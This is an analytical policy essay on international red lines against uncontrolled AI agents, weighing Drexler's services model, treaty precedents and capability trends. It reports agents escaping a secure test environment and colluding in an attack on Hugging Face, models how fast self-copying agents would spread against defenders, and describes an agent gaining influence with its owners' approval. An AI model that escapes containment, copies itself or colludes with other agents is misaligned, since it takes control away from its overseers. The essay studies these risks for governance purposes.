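Companies that agree on limits among themselves face a legal risk in the United States. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on behalf of other subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

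The main evidence is a series of public statements on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and leaders of the other three companies expressed agreement. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and written that it would help if the government mediated such talks "or at least" enabled them.

According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to rivals privately agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. So even if they win, the case would hinder a voluntary pact more than a red line set by law.

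The legal risk also depends on what the companies agree to limit. Slowing self-improvement affects how quickly better products reach customers, which is the harm the plaintiffs allege, while stopping agents from copying themselves onto other people's computers doesn't deprive customers of anything they would want to buy. But a company's lawyers may advise against any joint limit while the case continues, which could delay the harmless agreements too.

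### Countries outside the agreement

How many countries need to join depends on the red line. Only a few have enough computing power to train the most advanced models, so a limit on self-improvement could work with a small group if it included the United States and China. A self-copying agent can use a server almost anywhere, so a red line on replication needs much wider membership.

Members would have some influence over countries that stayed out. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. Members could refuse to sell new chips to countries outside the agreement and track any chips they did sell.

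One way to track a chip is to send it a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel and video inspections of data centres as relatively established. Governments could test both on export controls before relying on them for a treaty, though such methods can only detect violations, not enforce the rules.

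This influence will not last. Ansari warns that so few companies may make the chips for only about as long as it takes to develop the best verification tools. Chips that countries already own would also remain outside the controls unless the owners declared them or inspectors found them.

### Whether an imperfect rule is still worth having

Arms control offers some evidence that governments need not wait until they can verify every part of a red line before agreeing to one. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides in the Cold War could not agree on inspections. Noema credits the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides met, with helping to bring about the treaty.

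The equivalent for AI might be to start with a rule on copying for large commercial developers, since auditors could already check most of their compliance.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less encouraging example because it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it. Yet most countries have kept to the ban, and hardly any government would now admit to having such weapons. A rule without inspections can change how most parties behave but fail to stop a determined violator.

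An engineer who sees an agent copying itself can also object more easily if her country has forbidden it, and insurers and large customers can ask for evidence of compliance. Companies sometimes hold back even without an agreed red line. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment.

Casper and colleagues add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but developers lacked strong enough incentives to use them. Even a red line with patchy checks could do a lot to reduce such carelessness.

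## How far the red lines meet the needs of a services-only world

General agents would probably appear even in a world full of AI services, and the services would make them easier to build. Drexler expected somebody to build one "unless actively prevented", and saw no sharp boundary between a safe service and an unsafe agent. Keeping a world services-only would therefore require rules that stop people from building uncontrolled agents, and perhaps defences against the agents they build anyway.

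### Preparing for agents

Drexler relied mainly on defences. If very capable services exist before the first dangerous agent, people can use them to prepare. AI teams would invent attacks, other AI teams would design protection against them, and governments would build the best designs with ample resources. Surveillance would limit what any untrusted party could physically do, and security services would block the remaining threats. An agent far more intelligent than any human would then face equally intelligent and much better equipped defences.

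Drexler's goal was looser than a services-only world, because he hoped that people could "coexist" with powerful agents that did not share their values.

Reviewers of Drexler's report asked where the time to prepare would come from, since someone who expected an agent to bring a decisive advantage would have one built immediately, before the defences were ready. Part of his 2019 answer was that general agents needed conceptual breakthroughs that services did not. That argument has held up poorly, and after large language models arrived, he accepted that such agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

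One reviewer added that the dangerous services would probably come first, because breaking into computers is a narrow technical problem, while judging how a new technology might destabilise a society takes broad understanding. Events in 2026 fit this worry fairly well. AI agents can already break into poorly defended servers, whereas chips that could help verify a treaty are at least five years away. The same hacking skills also help defenders find and fix flaws, so attackers may not keep their lead.

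An international limit on agents could give people the time they lack to build defences that can survive a violation. It would need to hold only until those defences were in place.

### Whether agents would win anyway

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the proposal with Drexler, doubted that services could compete with a single agent. In his view, a very powerful service is hard to make safe on its own, and weaker services are hard to combine into something that matches an agent. Much work is hard to divide between services. A person writing about a difficult theory keeps an overall impression of it in mind and revises it as she writes, and it is unclear how one service could do the understanding while another did the writing. Engineers could divide the work anyway, but systems that learn their own internal organisation have often outperformed systems that people designed by hand.

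Drexler replied that a single agent still has to plan, write and check, but hides these steps so that nobody can test them separately. Each side has since been partly right. One general model now does many jobs that Drexler had expected specialised systems to do. But developers still adapt such models to particular tasks, and Drexler's recent summary of his ideas, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, points to the success of products that combine several models and tools. That success only weakly supports his conclusion, because a combination of models can also pursue an open-ended goal.

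Ngo's stronger objection is that a company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve either the strategy one AI recommends or the way another carries it out. The separate systems would gradually merge into one that runs the firm, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, but he expected senior people to keep making the strategic decisions. He argued that quality matters more than speed in choosing a strategy, and that an AI able to make an excellent choice can also offer them several excellent options.

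Another reviewer compared such an executive to a driver who follows a navigation app but still notices when a road is closed. Ngo answered that she would be more like a board of directors that could stop the AI while it ran the company. He seems right that a human signature proves little. Her approval would not make the system a service if she could not tell a good plan from a bad one, or could not run the firm for a week without the system.

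People may also want an agent rather than a collection of tools, for example to earn them money without supervision. In *Keep The Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that companies will pay far more for a system that replaces an employee than for one that helps her. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists when people would still want agents as one of the questions Drexler leaves open.

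Connected services might also develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Drexler warned of this in 2019 and called for more research on how to avoid it. The attack on Hugging Face is a good example, because each agent involved had only one bounded task. Drexler thought designers could prevent collusion by using diverse systems with opposing roles, little shared memory and restricted communication. OpenAI's agents had a common aim and a way to communicate, so the attack shows what happens without his safeguards more than it refutes them. It does show that giving each agent a bounded task is not enough on its own.

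### Five requirements

These arguments imply five things that an agreement would need if it were to keep a world services-only.

**Scope.** The agreement must cover uncontrolled general agents, including those that do nothing else wrong.

**Participation.** Everyone able to build such an agent has to take part, or at least be subject to the rules. Suppose each capable party has a 1% chance per year of releasing an uncontrolled agent, independently of the others. With five parties, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is

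1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

With 200 parties it is 87%. Open-weight models push the number of capable parties up.

Drexler thinks that abundance would give rivals a reason to join. Suppose two countries each hold half the world's resources, and AI could multiply the total by 1,000. Let the value of wealth rise with its logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same. An equal split of the larger total is worth ln 1,000 = 6.9 to each country. In an evenly matched race, the winner might take 90% and the loser 10%. Compared with today, the winner's wealth would grow 1,800-fold and the loser's 200-fold, so the race is worth

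½ ln 1,800 + ½ ln 200 = 6.4.

Cooperation is better even if the race does no damage. Even a country certain of winning would prefer to split the growth if racing carried more than about an 8% risk of losing it altogether. But this calculation does not account for the fear that a rival with nine times your resources could use them against you. Drexler accepts that abundance does not solve this problem without inspection and strong defences.

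Someone other than the developer has to detect an uncontrolled agent. Inspectors would need to know how long the agent has been running, what it can decide alone and who could take over from it. Counting copies and checking for stolen passwords is not enough, because the agent may not have copied itself or stolen anything.

**Speed.** The response must come while people can still reverse what the agent has done. For a self-copying agent, the time available is roughly

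*d* × log₂ *N*,

where *d* is the time the number of copies takes to double and *N* is the number that defenders can remove at once. If they can clean 1,000 machines and the copies double every three days, they have about 30 days from the first copy. If the copies double every six hours, they have two and a half. The European Code's five-day limit for reporting escaped weights would be quick enough in the slower case and useless in the faster one. Australia learned of the break-in at its Medicare portal about three months later, which would be too late in both.

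The limit has to last as long as people can build dangerous agents and lack good defences against them. Even the group of five parties would have a 50% chance of at least one release within 14 years. The agreement must also survive changes of government and advances in AI that make its definitions or thresholds obsolete.

The table compares the main texts with these requirements. The Beijing lines and the Global Call's examples are proposals, so their entries describe what the drafters asked for. Governments or companies have adopted the other texts.

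| Text | Scope | Participation | Detection | Speed | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red lines | Partly: copying, self-improvement, undue power | None: no state has adopted them | Partly: registration, tests and audits | Partly: states could stop distribution | Untested |
| Global Call's examples | Partly: copying and failed off switches | None: no state has adopted them | Partly: an international body, still to be designed | Partly: operators must be able to switch systems off at once | Untested |
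| Seoul company commitments | Only if a company chooses to include such agents | Partly: 20 developers, some of them Chinese | Weak: companies largely judge themselves | Partly: a promise not to deploy | Weak: companies set the thresholds |
| Call for Control | Yes in principle: all AI under human control | Partly: without the US or China | Partly: asks for independent evaluators | Weak: a meeting | Weak: political |
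| US–China arrangements | No | Partly: the two leading powers only | Partly: incident warnings | Unclear | Weak: depends on two leaders |
| White House accord | No | Partly: six American companies | Partly: outside auditors | No | Weak: voluntary |
| Paris declaration | Partly: loss of control | Partly: without the US or China | Partly: incident warnings | Partly: shutdown of developers' own models | Weak: voluntary |
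| EU AI Act and Code | Partly: developers assess loss of control | Partly: developers that serve the EU market | Partly: tests and incident reports | Partly: reports within days, withdrawal from the market | Fairly strong: law with fines |

Even together, these texts leave gaps. The leaders' call has the widest scope, the American and Chinese arrangements include the two most important countries, and the European law has the most force. But the United States has not accepted the principle in the leaders' call, and Europe cannot fine a laboratory that does no business there. A general agent could run outside human control in a country that has signed no relevant agreement.

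### An agent that keeps every line

Suppose a shipping company assigns an AI agent to increase its profits over the next three years. The agent sets prices, chooses routes, signs contracts up to an agreed value and reports to the board each month. It runs continuously for eight months. It never copies itself, alters its own software or opens accounts beyond those the company has given it, and its reports are honest.

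This agent crosses none of the Beijing red lines. Like the trading system whose owner kept raising its limits, it gained its influence with approval. It is still a general agent, because its goal is open-ended and it chooses its own projects across finance, law, logistics and staffing. By the eighth month, the managers who used to plan the routes have left, and the contracts depend on one another in ways that nobody at the company can explain. The board can still switch the agent off, but doing so might stop the ships from sailing.

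Services could do much of the same work as a single agent. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes an arrangement in which several competing systems would each propose a plan for the next quarter and others would look for faults in the plans. The board would choose one, and separate systems would carry out its parts with fixed budgets and deadlines while others monitored the results. Decisions would be slower, and the company would need managers who understand the business well enough to choose, which are the drawbacks that a single agent removes.

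The red lines would still make the company's agent safer, because an agent that has not copied itself and uses only the access it was given stays in one place, where its owner can shut it down. However, they do not require anyone to shut down a general agent, or ensure that its owner can manage without it.

### A service that crosses a line

Suppose that an AI developer asks a research service for a model that is better than its current one at chemistry, mathematics and programming. The service has ten days and a fixed budget. It reads the literature, runs small experiments, trains the new model, hands it over with a report and shuts down.

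An AI system can be a service in Drexler's sense however capable it is. But if it builds a more capable AI system without human help, it crosses the Beijing line on self-improvement.

Forbidding this may still be sensible, because the new model could become the core of someone's general agent. But the service itself has not become an agent. The Beijing lines therefore restrict dangerous acts and abilities, but only partly restrict agency itself.

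### Limiting agency or generality directly

Several proposals go further than the red lines, and Aguirre's comes closest to a ban on general agents. In *Keep The Future Human* he argues that nobody should build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until their developers can guarantee that they are secure. He would allow "Tool AI", which people can control and which lacks at least one of the three properties. A highly intelligent but narrow protein-design system would qualify, and so would a knowledgeable assistant that takes no action on its own. The shipping agent would not qualify if it were intelligent enough.

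To enforce this, Aguirre wants governments to track the computing power that AI uses, cap it through law and hardware, and make developers strictly liable for highly autonomous general systems. Computing power is much easier to check than autonomy, but it is a rough substitute. A cap low enough to rule out dangerous agents would also rule out some useful services that run on the same models. A cap would also weaken over time. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a fixed cap would allow 27 times as much effective training after three years, so governments would have to keep lowering it.

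In October 2024, the London-based campaign group ControlAI published A Narrow Path, which proposes that governments prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years, license AI systems by how general their abilities are, and prohibit systems that can break out of their environment or improve other AI at machine speed. The fixed period addresses durability more directly than any other proposal here, and the licences would let regulators examine the shipping agent before the company used it. But the ban on rapid AI research would rule out the automated development of new services, which Drexler thought would bring most of the benefits. Supporters of the plan would accept that loss to gain time.

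Scientist AI is a technical design that Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed in February 2025 for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals in the world. One part would develop theories to explain what it observes, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system could also check another AI's planned action and block it if the estimated risk of harm were too high.

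Scientist AI would give people a powerful service that would not seek money or extra copies of itself, and it could supply some of the defences that Drexler wanted. Its main weakness is that someone else could turn it into an agent. A short program could ask the system which step would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer and ask again. The designers could make their own version refuse, but they could not stop a rival from building one that complied. Scientist AI would therefore make a ban on agents easier to obey, but the ban would still be needed.

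The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The prohibition is easy to understand and would stop the most dangerous systems whether or not they were agents. But an agent could be competent enough to run a shipping company without being superintelligent, and the prohibition would not restrict such an agent. It would also need a measurable definition of superintelligence, and somebody would have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

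*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes the same prohibition with the same two conditions. It also adds a clause that would apply much earlier, requiring independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system "where controllability is not obvious". The reviewers could forbid the system. This clause fits the shipping agent better than any other wording in these proposals, because it concerns how far people can control a system rather than whether the system has already done something forbidden. However, developers would have to guess which systems a reviewer would find obviously controllable.

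The declaration's supporters include Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, along with about 900 other people and more than 300 organisations. This range of supporters is evidence that support for such limits crosses party lines in the United States. The declaration's website reports a survey of 1,004 likely American voters in which 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, though this figure deserves some caution because the campaign published the survey itself.

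The table applies each proposal to the shipping agent and the research service.

| Proposal | Shipping agent | Research service | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Keep The Future Human* | Forbidden if highly intelligent, until proven secure | Allowed if narrow enough and under the cap | A cap on computing also restricts useful services |
| A Narrow Path | Would need a licence if general enough | Forbidden if it works at machine speed | Slower development of new services |
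| Scientist AI | An adviser would replace it | Could suggest designs but not act on them | Other developers can still build agents |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Allowed | Allowed unless the new model would be superintelligent | Leaves today's general agents alone |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Needs independent review first | Probably needs review; forbidden if designed to improve itself | Unclear which systems need review |

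## Whether red lines lead to stronger limits on agents

Red lines on copying and power-seeking would let the shipping agent carry on working, but their supporters can still defend them as a first step. A government that refuses to restrict general agents today might ban a few extreme acts now and accept more later. This stepping-stone argument makes four claims:

1. Rival states can agree on the worst outcomes before they agree on anything else.
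2. Their agreement creates institutions, such as inspectorates and channels for reporting incidents.
3. Those institutions make stricter limits possible.
4. All this happens before uncontrolled agents are widespread.

The argument needs all four. Someone who gave each claim a 70% chance, independently of the others, would give the whole argument

0.7⁴ = 0.24,

or about one chance in four. The claims probably aren't independent, since a single frightening accident could push rivals to agree, pay for inspectors and tighten the rules. That would raise the figure.

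Past international agreements offer some evidence. The Global Call's organisers cite the bans on biological weapons and on the spread of nuclear weapons, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and a UN declaration on human cloning. The long talks on autonomous weapons are a newer and more discouraging case.

### Can rivals agree on the worst outcomes?

The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, during the Cold War. The Americans sacrificed little by signing. President Nixon had already given up the country's biological weapons in 1969, and he privately considered the treaty meaningless because he thought nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack.

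The UN's attempt to ban human cloning suggests that pushing for a broad ban can prevent a narrow one. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning to produce a baby, which hardly any government wanted to allow. But the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research. The two sides never agreed, and in 2005 the General Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. A government that opposes limits on general agents might likewise refuse a ban on self-copying if it expects the ban to grow, so campaigners who present the ban as a first step toward wider limits could lose it.

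The signs for AI are mixed. Before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of their agenda. Two months earlier, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two countries as moving apart. They have since agreed to talk and to warn each other about incidents, but the agreement does not ban anything.

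The table sets the precedents beside two possible limits on AI.

| Subject | Stigma | What a ban costs | How easily outsiders can check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Strong | Little for states with nuclear weapons | Poorly; a weapons laboratory can look like any other | Binding ban, which the Soviet Union broke |
| Cloning a baby | Strong | Little | Fairly well; it needs a clinic, a mother and a child | Non-binding declaration and many national bans |
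| Ozone-damaging chemicals | Weak at first | Moderate; replacements were coming | Well; a few large companies made them | Binding treaty, tightened several times |
| Autonomous weapons | Growing | A large military advantage | Poorly; software decides how autonomous a drone is | No treaty |
| AI copying itself without approval | Strong | Little | Poorly for small groups of copies | No agreement |
| Uncontrolled general agents | Weak | A great deal of money | Poorly; agents and services can run on the same model | No agreement |

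A red line on AI systems copying themselves has two of the advantages that helped the bans on biological weapons and cloning, because most people find the idea alarming and companies earn nothing from it. A limit on general agents has neither advantage, since customers want such agents. Inspectors also cannot recognise a general agent from outside a data centre. In this respect general agents most resemble autonomous weapons, which governments have failed to ban. The precedents therefore give more support to a red line on copying than to the limits on general agents that supporters hope will follow.

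### Does an agreement create institutions?

A red line can lead to inspections if its text provides for them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged countries without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections, while the United Nations declaration on human cloning set up none. Governments began talks in 1995 to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The lack of inspectors had let the Soviet Union hide its biological weapons programme, and it also left room for suspicion of other countries. Some former Soviet biologists later said that intelligence officers had suggested the Americans were probably cheating too.

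With AI, some of the institutions have come first, without a red line. The United States and China have agreed to create an incident channel, and the companies in the White House accord must hire auditors. This slightly supports the argument that red lines lead to stronger limits, because governments can later give existing auditors a limit to check.

Voluntary inspectors have weak powers, though. METR could not publish the evidence that Anthropic redacted, whereas an inspector with legal powers could at least show it to a regulator in confidence.

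In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and release advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is more plausible for large developers than for someone running an open-weight model at home, so inspectors would probably start with companies that already admit auditors.

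### Do institutions lead to stricter limits?

The Montreal Protocol is the best case that red lines lead to stronger limits. In 1987 governments agreed that industrial countries would halve their use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals by the end of the 1990s. The treaty also required regular scientific reviews, and in 1990, after alarming new evidence, the parties replaced the halving with a complete phase-out. CeSIA's research agenda for red lines (2025) proposes studying the conditions that made this treaty possible.

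One of those conditions was that manufacturers could sell replacements. The nearest equivalent for AI would be Drexler's bounded services, if they could give customers most of what they want from a general agent. If Ngo is right that these services can't compete with general agents, governments would be asking companies to give up a product that has no substitute, which is much harder.

Limits on biological weapons also led to stricter ones, but slowly. A 1925 agreement banned their use in war, and the 1972 convention banned having them and committed its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectors, followed in 1993, 68 years after the 1925 agreement.

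Institutions can also block stricter limits, as happened in the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had come to rely on them. But they decide by consensus, so one country can block any decision.

António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for opening negotiations on autonomous weapons, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening them. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. Magnus Løvold (2026), whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* an early proposal to negotiate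 a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. Around two on Saturday morning, the draft still provided for states to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three.

The final text commits states to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but does not settle whether it will be legally binding. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that others might view it more pessimistically. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that states had only agreed to talk for a 14th year.

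Countries can negotiate a treaty outside a deadlocked forum. After talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to Ottawa, and they signed a separate treaty 14 months later. But the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on AI agents without the United States and China would miss most of the leading developers.

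Company thresholds have not led to stricter limits so far. In November 2025 CeSIA proposed merging the companies' own thresholds into a common minimum, starting with the lines that OpenAI and Anthropic had drawn for automated AI research. Like its present threshold, Anthropic's line at the time was two years' progress in one. The company put a normal year's gain at about 35-fold, so the line was

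35 × 35 = 1,225,

or roughly a thousandfold. Anthropic later reworded its threshold, and in November 2026 it announced that it had met the new version and carried on. Supporters of a common minimum can reply that the company noticed and said so, and that what was missing was a body able to order a pause. That is fair, but it means the stricter limit has to come from outside the companies.

### Diplomacy and capability since March 2024

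Governments had still not opened negotiations on red lines by 5 December 2026, almost 33 months after the Beijing list. By contrast, they signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985. CeSIA notes that several global treaties have followed a credible threat within two and a half years, and that time pressure is common in such cases.

AI moved much faster over the same period. METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's early data, gives 6.4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported up to 27 hours for public models, on newer and harder tasks. That is about 250 times as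 long, or eight doublings in 32 months. They put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the pace holds, the horizon after *t* months will be

27 × 2^(*t*/3.6) hours.

The table applies this to upcoming diplomatic dates. A second UN Global Dialogue on AI will meet in New York in May 2027, according to Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Euronews reported that Guterres, who leaves office at the end of 2026, wants a framework for managing AI risks within a year of his November appeal.

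| Date | Diplomacy | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Scientists write the Beijing list | About 6 minutes |
| March 2025 | A month after the Paris summit produced no thresholds | About 1 hour |
| November 2026 | Paris declaration, without red lines | Up to 27 hours |
| May 2027 | Second UN Global Dialogue | About 86 hours, if the trend holds |
| November 2027 | Guterres's target for a framework | About 270 hours, if the trend holds |

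The last figure is nearly seven working weeks. It is not a precise forecast, and METR changed its tasks over time, so the early and late figures are not strictly comparable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a time horizon describes the difficulty of mostly well-specified software tasks, not how long an agent can act alone. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails about half of the tasks of that length.

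These figures suggest that owners will soon have reason to let agents work for weeks without checking them, and that anyone who wants to misuse an agent will have a more capable one. They do not show that uncontrolled agents are spreading. Forecasts are also changing quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's most bullish forecaster, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all expected it in 2027.

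Even the pace of the Montreal Protocol would be too slow to keep up with AI agents. After the discovery of the ozone hole, governments took 28 months to reach a first agreement and another 33 to agree on a phase-out of the chemicals responsible. If they moved at the same pace after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, they would sign a first treaty in November 2028 and a stricter one in August 2031. At METR's current rate, the length of tasks AI agents can complete would double about 17 times by then.

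Two things could narrow the gap. Governments and companies signed four agreements in the seven weeks after the summer's breaches became public, so alarm speeds them up. A limit on self-improvement would slow the technology, so if red lines are to be a step toward stronger limits, it makes sense to start there, despite the companies' resistance. Without such a limit, the weakest of the four claims seems to be that there is enough time.

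### Objections to starting with weak lines

Some critics fear that red lines would give false assurance. If a government announces that every leading model has passed a test for self-replication, the public may think the models are under control, although the test shows little about an agent that runs a shipping company. Supporters reply that companies already give weak assurance by judging themselves, and that a common test run by outsiders would at least expose companies that had judged themselves too generously.

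A short list of red lines may also make everything else look approved. A developer could defend the shipping agent by saying it crosses none of the agreed lines. Something similar nearly happened to the autonomous weapons text. Løvold reports that one draft would mainly have clarified existing law and added new rules only "where necessary". Drafters can guard against this by writing the next step into the first agreement, as the Biological Weapons Convention did for chemical weapons. The Beijing scientists did a little of this by calling their list non-exhaustive. Neither measure forces anyone to take the next step, but both make it harder to claim that no further limits are needed.

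Campaigning for weak lines could also use up scarce political effort. Fourteen years of talks on autonomous weapons have occupied diplomats and campaigners who might have accomplished more elsewhere. CeSIA itself worries about badly chosen lines, noting in its agenda that OpenAI was afraid to publish GPT-2, yet banning models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. Campaigners who raise false alarms may find that fewer people listen to them later.

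Within a year of launching the Global Call, CeSIA and The Future Society were asking for an enforced limit on recursive self-improvement, a more specific demand. So far, red lines do not seem to have distracted these groups from stronger measures. This is less clear for governments, which have limited willingness to negotiate and can present a weak declaration as progress.

### Whether to demand a halt instead

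Others think that only a halt to the development of superintelligence would be enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to achieve one. They argue that if an AI system surpassed people as far as people surpass animals, a list of forbidden acts would not restrain it, because it could find a harmful act that nobody had listed or stop anyone from enforcing the list. On this view, pursuing red lines as a first step would waste years while development continued toward superintelligence.

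A halt would also be easier to monitor, because it would apply to large training runs, which inspectors can track more easily than an agent's conduct. But it would require far more of governments. The United States rejects international rules on AI altogether, and in Geneva it joined Russia in weakening a text on weapons that 98 states wanted to regulate. A government that refused a ban on self-copying seems unlikely to accept a halt to its most valuable industry. Supporters of a halt can answer that leaders who came to believe they might lose control of AI would want a halt and would have little use for anything less.

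The two camps disagree about whether to ask for the largest limit first, but their positions are closer than they seem. A ban on superintelligence is itself a red line, and the Global Call's supporters defend the red line on self-improvement as a way to stop the systems that would lead to superintelligence. CeSIA also suggests adapting the institute's draft treaty.

### Evidence that would count for each side

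A verified common threshold would be strong evidence for the stepping-stone view. For example, the United States and China might adopt the same test for self-replication and let someone other than the developer run it, and a developer might then hold back a model that failed. The evidence would be stronger if a tighter limit followed within a year, because that would show that the institution could go beyond its first task. Nothing of this kind had happened by 5 December 2026. Six American companies are due to have auditors by 31 December, which offers an early, weaker test. If an auditor reports a serious failing and the company changes its plans, that would show that voluntary institutions can do more than their critics expect.

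A breach that brings no response would count heavily against the idea that red lines lead to stronger limits. If an agent copied itself out of a company that had accepted a shared limit, and no government imposed a penalty, ordered a shutdown or stopped the next training run, other companies would learn that breaking the limit had no consequences. A stricter limit would then be less credible. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches are imperfect examples because no shared red line applied to them. They led to investigations, a diplomatic complaint and several new agreements, but none of the agreements forbids a repeat.

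Some critics fear that red lines give false assurance. Their case would be stronger if a minister cited the White House accord as a reason not to pass a law, or if a developer told a court that its agent did nothing on the forbidden list. If the United States and China negotiated a common cap on training runs without first agreeing on red lines, that would support those who want to go straight to a halt.
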